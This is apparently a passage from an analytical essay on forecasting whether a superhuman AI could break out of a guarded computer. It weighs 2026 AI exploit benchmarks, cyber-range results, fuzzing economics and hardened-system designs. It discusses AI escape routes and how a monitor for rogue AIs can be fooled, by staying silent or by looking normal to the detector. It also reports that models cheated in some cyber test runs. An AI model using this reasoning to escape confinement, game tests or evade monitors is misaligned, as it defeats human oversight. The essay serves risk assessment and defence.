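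Secret breaks matter more for judging what the best attackers can do. In the DES case, at least two organisations understood a powerful class of attack 16 years before it appeared in print. Anyone who measures human skill by published research will therefore underestimate how capable an attacker must be to count as superhuman. An AI that rediscovers an unpublished method may look superhuman to the public even though a government agency already knew the method.

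## How have AI attackers done when their failures are counted?

Intelligence agencies can hide their failures, and human hackers often don't write theirs down. A company that tests an AI model usually has a log of every run, so it can easily count the failures. Several AI developers and outside testers published such counts in 2026. The success rates they reported range from zero to 100 per cent, partly because the tasks differed greatly and partly because the models improved a lot during the year.

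### Mythos Preview's first results

Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, the model that found the way to crash OpenBSD, on about a thousand open-source projects that fuzzers had already tested heavily. Carlini and colleagues ran the model once at each of the projects' roughly 7,000 entry points, where a program takes in outside data. They graded the worst crash from each run from one to five, where a five meant that the attacker could decide which instructions the program would run next.

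The model scored a one or a two in 595 runs. In ten others it scored a five, each time against a different, fully updated target. Anthropic's earlier models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 had each scored a three once and nothing higher.

The ten targets are 0.14 per cent of the 7,000 entry points and, if each belongs to a different project, about 1 per cent of the projects. An attacker who would accept control of any of the thousand programs would then have ten to choose from after a single pass, while one who needed a particular program would have had about a 1 per cent chance of getting it. A spy with a single target is in the second position, and so is an AI confined to one guarded computer. More runs would raise both figures, since one run per entry point is a light search.

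Another experiment tested only whether a model could turn known flaws into exploits. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in the part of Firefox that runs scripts from web pages, and Mozilla had repaired them. Given the old version, Opus 4.6 wrote a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times and got part of the way in another 29. Anthropic did not publish the exact number of attempts, so Mythos Preview's success rate is unknown, but the improvement is very large. The target was a test program that imitated Firefox without its sandbox, so these exploits would not have taken over a real user's computer. Carlini and colleagues also report exploits that escaped a browser's sandbox, but they don't say how many attempts were made.

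For Linux, the researchers gave the model a list of 100 known flaws in the kernel. It picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote a working exploit for more than half of them. It therefore succeeded on more than 50 per cent of the flaws it tried, but possibly on as few as 21 per cent of the flaws on the list. Skipping the other 60 flaws raised its success rate in the same way that a hacker's decision not to register for Pwn2Own raises the success rate there.

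Carlini and colleagues also report some clear failures. In several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, Mythos Preview found new memory flaws, many of which an outsider could trigger over a network. It could not turn any of these flaws into a remote attack, because the kernel has several layers of defence. It did better when it started as an ordinary user, producing nearly a dozen exploits that each combined two, three or four flaws to gain an administrator's powers.

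Mythos Preview found a flaw in a virtual machine monitor but could not produce a working escape, a failure that matters more for confining an AI. A virtual machine monitor is the program that keeps customers' virtual machines separate on a shared computer. The developers of this one had used a memory-safe language, which normally stops a program from writing outside its own memory. Such languages let programmers switch the protection off where a program has to deal directly with hardware, and the flaw was in one of those places. Someone inside a virtual machine could have used it to corrupt the monitor's memory and probably to crash the whole computer.

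This is only weak evidence that the monitor was safe. The flaw was real, and a better attacker might have found a way to use it. Carlini and colleagues expect hard barriers to remain important, but they expect defences that work mainly by making an attack tedious to weaken, since a model can get through tedious steps quickly.

### From known flaws to real systems

By May 2026, academics had built harder tests because the existing ones no longer separated the best models. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports Mythos Preview's results on them. One of these, ExploitBench, consists of 41 repaired flaws in V8, the script engine inside Google's Chrome. The model receives the flawed version and the repair, and has to build an exploit. Over six tries at each flaw, Mythos Preview took full control of the engine for 21 of the 41, while the next best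 system on the scoreboard did so for two. Later in the year, according to SecurityWeek, OpenAI reported a perfect score for its GPT-6 Astra.

ExploitGym is larger, with 898 repaired flaws and a limit of two hours for each. Its main results come from runs with certain defences switched off. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks, or 17 per cent, compared with 15 tasks for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview got in another 69 times by a route other than the assigned flaw. The testers did not count these as successes, but an attacker would. A forecaster who considers only one route will underestimate an attacker who can look for others.

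One ExploitBench result suggests an ability beyond that of some human experts. Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that worked almost every time for a flaw whose known exploits were unreliable. Seunghyun Lee, who helped build the test, had privately discussed the plan the model used with the person who wrote an earlier exploit, and the two had dismissed it as too complex. The model therefore carried out an idea that specialists already had, rather than discovering a kind of attack that people had missed.

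These tests all give the model a flaw to start from. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, describes a different set of challenges in *FrontierCyber*. They use real phones, databases, networks and other products, with no planted flaws and no hint about where to look. The company predicted how hard each challenge would be. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

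| Predicted difficulty | Solved by GPT-5.6 Sol | Solved by GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 challenges | 15% | 38% |

The older model did slightly better on the Hard challenges than on the Easy ones, so the company predicted poorly which challenges are difficult for models. The Elite group is an exception, since neither model solved anything in it, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the group must be small. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 challenges in all and no more than about 17 per cent of any group, so there must have been roughly 195 challenges outside the Elite group, which leaves at most about thirty in it. By the formula for a run of failures, thirty failures can't rule out a success rate of 9 per cent.

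GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several zero-days during the test, including one that let it run commands on servers with a widely used database. It also took over the script engine of a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the sandbox for that challenge. Irregular concluded that the model's successes did not extend to fully hardened targets. In a separate set of short tasks, the model was no better than its predecessor at avoiding detection (52 per cent against 51). Finding flaws and staying hidden seem to be different skills, and only the first improved much between these two models.

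### Attacks on whole networks

An intruder who wants a company's secrets usually has to get through many machines, and one failure can end the attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures this with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to work through by itself. The first to receive much attention was The Last Ones, a small company network with 32 steps between the start and the goal. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports results on it for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. NIST later tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, on the same network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) report results for the hardest range, Zero Energy.

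| Simulated network | Model | Completed attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview (newer version) | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview (newer version) | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

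Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent, and six in ten with anything from 26 to 88 per cent. The difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones could therefore be luck.

The Zero Energy results can't be luck. To find the lowest success rate compatible with twelve successes in a row, we can use the formula for a run of failures the other way round:

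p¹² = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.78.

GPT-6.2 Astra's chance of breaking this network in a given run is therefore probably at least 78 per cent. But all twelve runs were against the same network, so they are strong evidence of how reliable the model is there and much weaker evidence of how it would do against a hundred different companies. DARPA's 980 processors had a similar limitation, because most were copies of a few designs.

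AISI designed Zero Energy to be much harder than The Last Ones. It has stronger security controls, experts reviewed its design, and unlike The Last Ones, it has no route in that its builders put there on purpose. According to Thesis9, AISI spent five months building it and expected it to remain difficult for some time. The two Astra models solved it the first time AISI used it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost for a success was about $168, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes.

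Selection is a small problem here, because AISI chose the network before it knew the results and published the failures of GPT-5.6 Sol alongside the successes. Those failures also show how quickly a count can go out of date. A company with the same network might have felt safe after watching GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, fail to break in. Within months, two newer models would have broken in every time. The failures also don't set an upper limit on what GPT-5.6 Sol could do, because AISI thought it might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

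In other ways, the tests favoured the attackers. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. Nobody was watching the network, so a clumsy attack carried no penalty. A configuration mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, though it gave them no passwords. That extra access is a significant head start for an attacker outside a company's network. It matters less if the worry is an AI that already works inside the network, because such an AI would have at least as much access. The absence of defenders matters in both cases.

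Models sometimes reach a goal by breaking the rules of the test, so a count of successes can overstate a model's ability unless somebody checks how it succeeded. The Decoder reports that AISI found cheating in 7.8 to 14.1 per cent of the cyber test runs of five earlier models.

### How many reported flaws are real?

The number of successes also depends on who judges them. When an AI company says its model has found thousands of flaws, the software's maintainers may disagree. The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, have published their verdicts.

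Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, describes the first report in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). Someone with access to Mythos Preview used it to examine curl's 178,000 lines of code and sent the maintainers a list of five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, they accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Of the other four, they judged one an ordinary bug and three false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already describes. Stenberg concluded that the excitement over the model had been mainly marketing.

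But the five were what remained after years of searching. Other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 repairs in the previous eight to ten months, including fixes for a dozen or more vulnerabilities. The first tools had found the easy flaws. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* reports that some experts disagreed with Stenberg and took the result as evidence of curl's strength. One list for one program isn't enough to show which explanation is right. A fair comparison would require running each tool on the same untouched code.

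Later events showed that the single flaw in May was a poor guide to how many curl had left. Stenberg reports in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the maintainers planned an October 2026 release to fix 22 flaws, then brought it forward because one of them was rather serious. By late November they had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, compared with 188 published in the project's whole history up to May. People and AI tools both contributed to the 81, so the figure can't be credited to any one model.

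Anthropic's second list was longer. In November its scanning service for open-source software sent curl's maintainers 45 claimed vulnerabilities. *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports that 41 of them were real problems, of which the maintainers classed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and 36 as ordinary bugs. Three others weren't bugs, and the last was completely wrong, with a suggested repair that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

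The maintainers had recently raised their standard for what counts as a vulnerability, which lowered that figure. As with OpenBSD's count of remote holes, the people who keep the count also define what it includes. Overworked maintainers have a reason to dismiss an unlikely danger, while companies that sell AI have a reason to emphasise it.

Anthropic's own figures look much better. Carlini and colleagues hired security experts to review 198 of Mythos Preview's reports, and the experts gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89 per cent of cases. But the reports were not a random sample, because the company sent its most severe findings for review first, and the experts did not have to maintain the software. Carlini and colleagues also say that Opus 4.6 had earlier produced 112 reports of memory errors in Firefox, and that Mozilla found every one to be real. This result is harder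 to dismiss because Mozilla maintains Firefox.

The kind of flaw probably explains much of the difference. An automatic tool can detect when a program writes outside its memory, so the model can check such a finding before anyone sees it. However, no tool can decide whether a strange but documented behaviour of curl endangers its users. The May report on curl found no memory errors, so everything on the list was a matter of judgement.

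### What the companies chose to describe

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview's results in April, developers had fixed less than 1 per cent of the flaws it had found. Anthropic therefore kept the unfixed ones secret and described a few examples. This was responsible, but outsiders could not tell whether the examples were typical. Carlini and colleagues thought that the exploits they could discuss were among the simplest. If so, the examples make the model look weaker than it was.

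Anthropic published fingerprints of several secret reports to show that it was not inventing the findings it had withheld. It made the fingerprints with a hash function that has no known collisions, so anyone can check that a report matches when Anthropic releases it. This is a little like registering a clinical trial in advance, since it commits the company to particular claims before outsiders can judge them. But the fingerprints cover only a small number of the thousands of findings, and they don't record failed searches.

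The best-known example was a flaw in FreeBSD, another free operating system, that gave an outsider complete control of certain file servers. It had gone unnoticed for 17 years. Mythos Preview found it and wrote the exploit without human help after the first request. Critics disputed how novel this was. In 2007, MIT fixed a very similar mistake in its own software for the same login protocol, so the model could have learned the pattern from public records. Another company had got the older Opus 4.6 to exploit the FreeBSD flaw, though with human guidance.

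The criticism hardly makes the result less dangerous, because nobody had noticed the mistake in FreeBSD, and the servers were open to anyone who did. But a model that recognises an old mistake in new code has wide knowledge and patience, which supports a forecast of many more exploits of familiar kinds, not of new attack classes. Carlini and colleagues accept that the model used well-known techniques, but reply that most human attackers do the same. Stenberg wrote in May that no AI had yet reported a new kind of vulnerability in curl, only new instances of the usual ones.

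In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in is famous, but nobody has published a count of comparable attempts that failed.

### A list of old ciphers

For old ciphers, a list of unsolved cases existed before the AI models arrived. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who studies the history of codes, keeps an online list of unsolved historical ciphers. In October 2026, *‘Mixed feelings’*, a report by the news agency AFP, said that people using general-purpose AI models had cracked most of the list since mid-September. Carter Church, an engineer, took six hours to read an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals using GPT-6 Astra.

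The list is much better evidence than a collection of famous solutions, because an observer could have made a forecast about the whole list in August and checked it in October, and because the ciphers that are still unsolved remain on it. It contained only ciphers that everyone who tried had failed to solve, so one might have expected them to be hard.

However, people had neglected many of these ciphers. A letter from a minor diplomat might have attracted a handful of amateurs in two centuries, each with only some evenings to spend on it. Clerks had to encrypt such letters by hand, which limited how complicated the methods could be. An AI that could search tirelessly broke most of the list within weeks, as one would expect if a lack of attention had protected the ciphers. AES has had thousands of expert attackers, and its designers knew what such attackers could do, so the fall of the old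 ciphers is very little evidence about how secure AES is.

False solutions are a danger with any old cipher, because an eager solver can find words in nonsense. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed in the 1940s how much text is needed to rule this out. Take a cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another. It has 26! possible keys, or about 2⁸⁸. Ordinary English is so predictable that each letter of a message removes about 3.2 bits of uncertainty about the key, so the length at which only one sensible solution is likely to remain is

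88 / 3.2 ≈ 28 letters.

A full letter to a general is far longer than that. More elaborate ciphers need more text, so even a fluent solution to a short note in one of them may be wrong.

### One attack and three results for the defence

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with results found by an unreleased Claude model. One describes an attack, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. AI companies rarely announce an attack together with results that favor defenders.

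A lattice is a regular grid of points. Lattice-based encryption relies on problems such as finding the grid point nearest to a given position, which is easy in two dimensions but seems extremely hard in the hundreds of dimensions that encryption usually uses. Several of NIST's new standards use structured lattices, whose extra symmetry makes the keys smaller. Cryptographers had long worried that the symmetry might also help an attacker.

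The attack uses a quantum computer to solve certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. The time such an attack needs grows faster than any fixed power of the size of the problem, n, but far more slowly than 2ⁿ. One function that grows in this way is n raised to the power log₂ n. For n = 1,024, the two are

1,024¹⁰ = 2¹⁰⁰ and 2¹⁰²⁴.

The difference is enormous in theory, but 2¹⁰⁰ steps would still take about 40,000 years at a billion billion steps a second, and no quantum computer comes close to that speed. The resources a real attack needs also depend on details that this comparison leaves out. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break the standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA, though the panel expects the attack to improve.

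Of the AI results here, this one best fits the argument about superhuman attackers, because it is a new method for attacking problems that many capable people had studied. But it is some way from breaking anything in use.

The papers don't count attacks that the model tried without learning anything worth publishing, so the ratio of three to one is not a success rate for defenders. But a security proof can be worth more than a long run of failed attacks, which have to be counted again for each new model. Typically, a cryptographer proves that anyone who could break a system could also solve some other problem that seems hard. This protection holds against every attacker, including a superhuman one, unless the other problem turns out to be easy.

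Anthropic could publish the attack because it put no one in immediate danger. It withheld the weaknesses it found in encryption already in use, so its public record on cryptography now leaves out important successes as well as failures.

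## Which past attackers and systems resemble a future AI attack?

AI models' measured success rates in 2026 ranged from zero to 100 per cent, and human attackers' rates varied nearly as widely. To estimate the chance that a future AI will break out of a particular guarded computer, one has to choose which of these results to use.

In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, the philosopher Alan Hájek describes the general problem that we can classify one event in several ways, and its probability changes with the classification. To estimate the chance that a 60-year-old woman who smokes and runs marathons will live to 80, an insurer could look up how many 60-year-old women do, how many smokers do, or how many marathon runners do, and would get three different answers. The class of women exactly like her would be the most relevant, but she is its only member, and we don't yet know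 whether she will reach 80.

Hájek argues that this problem, usually treated as a defect of frequentism, also affects forms of the rival theories. Frequentism defines a probability as a share of some class of cases. The affected rivals include forms of subjectivism, which defines a probability as a person's degree of belief. A forecaster therefore can't escape the problem by calling 20 per cent a personal estimate, because anyone can ask why it isn't 2 per cent, and the answer will be a comparison with other cases. Hájek proposes treating every probability as conditional on some description of the case. It then makes no sense to ask for the one true chance that the AI escapes, but the forecaster still has to choose a description to act on.

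The reference class problem is less severe for someone who makes many predictions at once. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can then reduce it efficiently, although they can't solve it for an individual case. Statistics might help predict how many of ten thousand companies will be broken into by criminals with AI tools next year, but they are much less help in predicting whether one AI will escape from one laboratory's computer.

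### Why the attacker and the system belong together

How often attacks succeed depends on both the kind of attacker and the kind of system, so neither has a fixed rate of its own. GPT-5.6 Sol never got through the UK institute's Zero Energy network, while GPT-6.2 Astra got through it every time. In Berlin, contestants broke Windows 11 in five out of five entries and web browsers in one out of six.

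Averages over mixed targets can rank attackers in the wrong order. In this invented example, a criminal gang and an intelligence agency each make 1,000 attempts.

| Attacker | Ordinary networks | Guarded networks | All attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal gang | 360 of 900 (40%) | 1 of 100 (1%) | 361 of 1,000 (36%) |
| Intelligence agency | 80 of 100 (80%) | 90 of 900 (10%) | 170 of 1,000 (17%) |

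The agency succeeds twice as often as the gang against ordinary networks and ten times as often against guarded ones. Its overall success rate is still less than half the gang's, because it mostly attacks guarded networks. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. A forecaster who used each group's overall rate to predict its success against a guarded network would be badly wrong about the gang and somewhat wrong about the agency.

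A forecast should therefore consider an attacker and a system together, including where the attacker starts and what it wants. No past pairing matches a superhuman AI on a guarded computer, but each is similar in some respects, so it helps to know what we would predict from each and where the similarity ends.

### Human attackers

We know most about criminals, and if AI attackers behave like them, we should expect a lot of ordinary damage and few surprises. Criminals reuse known flaws and stolen passwords, and ignore most working exploits because cheaper methods are profitable. AI has lowered their costs further. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* describes a criminal's AI that chose which data to steal, worked out how much to demand and wrote the extortion emails. Another criminal used Anthropic's Claude to create and market ransomware. A Chinese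 company, Cyberspike, released a tool called Villager that uses the DeepSeek model to automate an attack from start to finish.

Past criminals are a good guide to what people will do with capable AI tools, which make familiar crimes easier to commit. But a criminal who meets resistance can choose another victim, so past crimes tell us little about an AI that needs to break into one particular machine.

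Intelligence agencies are a better match for that situation. They pursue particular targets for years, and they often go through people or suppliers when the target itself is too hard to attack. In 2024 an engineer noticed that logging in to a machine took a fraction of a second longer than it should. Torchbearer Community's *Robust to what?* recounts how the delay led to the discovery of a backdoor in xz Utils, a compression library that many Linux systems rely on. Whoever planted it had spent several years winning the trust of the library's maintainers. Nobody has publicly established who that was, but the patience looks like that of an intelligence agency.

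The xz case suggests that a patient attacker doesn't have to break into a well-guarded system if it can contribute to the software the system runs. An AI that writes code for other people is well placed to do this. But intelligence agencies can also rent an office next door, bribe an employee or intercept a parcel, while an AI confined to a computer would have to persuade a person to do such things for it.

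The comparison that believers in superhuman hackers most need is with all the world's security researchers, working much faster. That group did find Rowhammer and Spectre, so the same work at higher speed should produce more attack classes. How many more depends on how much of the work is thinking. Suppose researchers publish a new class of hardware attack every four years, and an AI thinks fifty times as fast as they do. That seems to promise about a dozen new classes a year. But if a fifth of the researchers' time goes on experiments that the AI can't hurry, the whole job speeds up by a factor of only

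1 / (0.2 + 0.8/50) ≈ 4.6,

which gives a little more than one new class a year. Engineers know this as Amdahl's law. An AI with its own laboratory could get round part of the limit by running many experiments at once, and an AI on a guarded computer could not. The research community also publishes its attacks, so that manufacturers can respond. A hostile AI would keep them to itself, and each one would stay useful for longer.

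Another comparison matches today's hackers with systems that are decades old. A competent hacker today could probably take over a fully updated office computer from 1996 in minutes. If a superhuman AI is as far ahead of us as we are of the engineers of 1996, it will take over our best systems just as easily. This argument has some force, since those engineers were capable and still did not know how exposed they were.

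A hacker who attacks thirty-year-old software today can use thirty years of published reports on its flaws, and the manufacturers stopped repairing much of that software long ago. An AI that attacks a current system won't have the reports that future researchers will publish. A fairer test would use an old system that few people had and whose flaws nobody ever published. Simple designs have also resisted attack much better than office computers. The practical way to break DES, which dates from 1977, is still to try all its keys. McEliece's encryption scheme of 1978 needs larger keys than McEliece first suggested but is otherwise still secure. Both examples were chosen because they survived, so they show only that nearly fifty years of progress doesn't break everything.

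### Search tools and the price of the next flaw

A fuzzer can run without rest and needs only computing time, so in those respects it resembles an AI more than a person does. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied what an attacker gains by running one on more machines. They used more than four years of processor time to test almost 300 open-source programs with two leading fuzzers. They then estimated the effect of adding machines by scaling down the recorded times, assuming that twice as many machines generate twice as many inputs per minute. This ignores the difficulty of coordinating the machines, so it overstates the attacker's gain.

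Twice as many machines found the same flaws in half the time. But each additional flaw found within the original time required multiplying the number of machines, so the number needed grew exponentially.

Böhme and Falk illustrate this with an imaginary month at Google, which was running its fuzzers on 25,000 machines. Google has stopped finding flaws, so it moves to 2.5 million machines, finds five critical flaws and repairs them. An attacker with the same fuzzer and 250 million machines, a hundred times as many, should then find at most five more. At five flaws per hundredfold increase, each flaw requires about 2.5 times as many machines as the one before, since 2.5⁵ is about 100.

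The cause is that flaws differ enormously in how easy they are to hit. If pᵢ is the chance that one random input triggers flaw i, the expected number of flaws found after n inputs is

S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ].

If an input triggers flaw i with probability pᵢ, then n inputs will almost certainly miss the flaw when n is much smaller than 1/pᵢ and almost certainly find it when n is much larger. Suppose an input triggers the easiest flaw half the time, the next a quarter of the time, and each later flaw half as often as the one before. Flaw i then turns up after about 2ⁱ inputs, so n inputs find about log₂ n flaws. A thousand inputs find about ten flaws, a million about twenty, and a billion only about thirty.

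This helps a defender who searches first, because anyone who runs the same fuzzer afterwards has to spend several times as much to find even one flaw that the defender missed. But the law only makes the number of flaws per doubling constant, and that number can be large. In one simulation, Böhme and Falk spread 1,000 flaws over 32 doublings, so each doubling uncovered about 31. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) considers the extreme possibility that flaws in software are dense in the mathematical sense, meaning that between any two there is always another. If that is even roughly true of a program, its defenders won't run out of flaws to fix, however much they spend.

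The law also depends on that spread of difficulty. If a program has only one flaw left, doubling the number of machines roughly doubles the chance of finding it, until that chance gets close to certainty.

Quillette's *Move 37 and the Coming Mindhack* (2026) points out that a language model takes a different path each time someone prompts it, so a thousand runs could keep turning up new flaws with no guarantee of finding them all. Language models resemble fuzzers in this way. More runs of one model should therefore turn up new flaws less and less often, as more fuzzing does, though nobody seems to have measured how quickly the rate falls.

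Unlike a bigger budget, a better model changes the chances pᵢ themselves, as happened with the old flaw in FFmpeg. Böhme and Falk's result is therefore a sound guide to what an attacker gains from a bigger budget, but almost no guide to what it gains from a new model. This implies that searching with last year's model protects a defender well against attackers who have the same model, but much less against those who have this year's.

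### What AI did to mathematics in 2026

Believers can point out that AI has already overturned expectations about problems that resisted people for decades. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for the solution of each of seven mathematics problems, and mathematicians solved one in the next 25 years. Six were still open at the start of 2026, and by the end of November AI had helped to settle two of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow and the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers. A Yam News report on the prize problems (November 2026) listed the other four as open at least in part.

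AI solved two of the six problems on the list in a year, far above the human rate, and nobody chose the list to suit AI. This supports the premise that a more capable searcher finds more. AI didn't solve the other four, though that may reflect how much effort the companies put into each problem more than the limits of AI's ability. Live Science reported in *“Why would you ruin your career?”* (September 2026) that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours, or about a century of continuous work in total.

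Some of the new mathematical results found with AI help look a lot like exploits. An AI model helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about algebra that had stood for many decades. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), Terence Tao noted that anyone can check the counterexample extremely quickly, but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. An attack that opens a trusted system is also quick to check and highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

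A mathematician can succeed by either proving or refuting a conjecture, but an attacker succeeds only if the system has a usable hole. People had spent decades reducing the number of steps needed to multiply two large n-by-n tables of numbers from about n³ to about n^2.37. As Andreas Maier (November 2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, OpenAI's AI reduced it to about n^2.25 and then proved that no method can do better, although many researchers had expected the limit to be n². That proof was a success in mathematics, but an attacker would fail if it reached a similar limit. Some computer systems may have no usable hole left to find, however intelligent the attacker is.

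Mathematics is also unusually convenient for an AI. Everything it needs is in the problem statement and the published literature, it can make wrong attempts without penalty, and the problem doesn't change while it works. These conditions nearly hold when an AI looks for a flaw in published source code, but not when it tries to break into a running machine whose exact configuration is secret.

### Networks and shared computers

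The systems an AI might attack vary at least as much as the attackers. A company network has many machines, many users and a few systems that somebody forgot to update. According to Torchbearer Community, Verizon's 2026 data breach report found that software flaws were attackers' most common way in for the first time in the report's nineteen years, and that 48 per cent of breaches involved a third party such as a supplier. Where results for such networks have been counted, from American weapons to the UK institute's ranges, attackers have fared much better than defenders, even without a new class of attack. A superhuman attacker would probably get into nearly any ordinary network it had time to work on.

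A widely repeated remark suggests that secret government networks are no better. According to Torchbearer Community, among others, General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA, said that Mythos “broke into almost all of our classified systems” within hours. Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) traces the words to Senator Mark Warner, who attributed them to the head of the NSA at a Senate hearing on 11 June. Rudd does not appear to have said them in public, and the NSA declined to comment. An anonymous official told the AP that the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours during a joint test with intelligence agencies, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time.

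The official's version is much weaker than the senator's, and it is the one to use. We should expect a capable model to find some vulnerabilities in a large collection of government computers. Neither version includes the number of systems, the model's initial access or the number of failures, so we can't calculate a success rate from either.

General-purpose computers that run strangers' code are a second class of target. Cloud servers run programs for anyone who pays, browsers run programs from every page they open, and a machine that hosts an AI agent runs whatever the agent writes. Torchbearer Community cites a theoretical reason for pessimism about such machines. No program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it will do something malicious, so a general system that lets users share programs freely can't be guaranteed to keep malicious ones out. The theorem is sound,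 but an owner can avoid this problem by refusing every program that lacks a proof of good behaviour, or by running only one program. Few owners do either, because both make the computer less useful.

Quillette quotes Facebook's former chief information security officer, who thought it “quite possible” that nothing written in memory-unsafe languages without formal methods is secure against superintelligent bug-finding machines. That category includes most of the software on a general-purpose computer. But even this pessimistic view excludes seL4, which its developers proved correct, and programs in languages that prevent memory errors.

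### Machines that run one program

The commenter anonymousaisafety used their list of conditions for Rowhammer, given earlier, to argue that engineers can already build systems that nobody can effectively hack. The commenter judges a system by what the attacker can control, and reasons that if the attacker controls nothing, the system is safe however clever the attacker is.

A computer built to be very hard to hack sits behind guards and locked doors, because an attacker with physical access can usually break in. It runs a single program from memory that its own software cannot rewrite, so an engineer has to connect a separate device by hand to change the program. It has no browser, no user accounts and no way to run code from anywhere else. Network equipment in front of it discards every message that doesn't have the expected form and limits how many get through. Legitimate messages have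 a fixed maximum size and carry cryptographic proof of who sent them. Where a failure would be dangerous, several computers do the same work and vote on the result. Some satellites and other safety-critical equipment work along these lines.

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI risk on LessWrong, is among those who think that only a superintelligence could build a complex system that could withstand an attack by another. Ruthenis attributes the disagreement over such claims to two ways of thinking that Gwern contrasts in *On Seeing Through and Unseeing*. A mathematician looks past a system's untidy details to a simpler and truer structure behind them, while a hacker works with the details. Ruthenis thinks that people who expect defences to hold are reasoning about the structure, and that a superintelligence would attack the details.

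The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Ruthenis's claim is about complex systems, and anonymousaisafety's recipe removes nearly everything that makes a system complex. The two largely agree about general-purpose computers. anonymousaisafety holds that anyone who runs untrusted code should expect to lose, because somebody will eventually find a side channel, and considers the usual software barriers futile.

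They do conflict over jobs that seem to need complexity. One reader asked anonymousaisafety about a system that monitors the world's computers for rogue AIs and shuts them down. It would have to take in enormous amounts of data, much of it under the AI's control, and analyse it with constantly updated software. The reader thought such a system must be hackable.

anonymousaisafety answered with a design. A large group of computers reads the traffic, and the design assumes that the AI may take over any of them. They can reach the central supervisor only through a small separate device that sends an alert in a fixed format. A captured computer can fill in the blanks with lies, but it can't send any other kind of message. If the format has room for a four-byte network address and a one-byte reason, there are 2⁴⁰ possible alerts, or about a trillion. That is too many to test one at a time, but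 engineers can sort them into groups that the supervisor handles identically and test each group. Every computer also sends a signal a hundred times a second to show that it is still running, so a crash doesn't go unnoticed. A person reviews each alert before anyone acts on it.

The design protects the supervisor well, but anonymousaisafety admits that it does not protect the judgement the supervisor relies on. A captured computer can keep sending its signal and never raise an alert, which has the same effect as a detector that fails to recognise the AI. The AI may not need to capture anything if it can behave in a way the detector classifies as normal. The recipe therefore works for a job that an engineer can specify completely, such as cutting the power when a signal stops, but not for one like recognising a dangerous AI, which nobody knows how to specify.

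It also assumes that the encryption is sound and that nobody has compromised the engineers' own tools before they load the program, which the xz case suggests could happen. If the program turns out to have a flaw, repair is slow because nobody can change the software remotely.

For an AI on a guarded computer, how tasks are divided among the devices matters more than the two writers' dispute. Nobody can run a large AI model on the kind of chip that controls a satellite. The model needs powerful general-purpose processors and a lot of software, and it is little use unless it can exchange complicated messages with people. The computer that holds the AI therefore belongs to the class that both writers expect to fail. The cable leaving the building, the power switch and the device that measures outgoing data can all belong to the class that anonymousaisafety expects to withstand attack.

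### One target or a hundred

An attacker that can choose its targets needs much less skill than one that can't. Suppose an AI has a 2 per cent chance of breaking into any given system. If it tries 100 systems and the results are independent, its chance of getting into at least one is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

An AI might attack 100 systems with only a 2 per cent chance of breaking into each. A sceptic who says that it will almost certainly fail against a particular system and a believer who says that it will almost certainly break into at least one could then both be right. To keep the chance of any break-in below 10 per cent, the systems' owners would have to reduce the risk for each to about 0.1 per cent.

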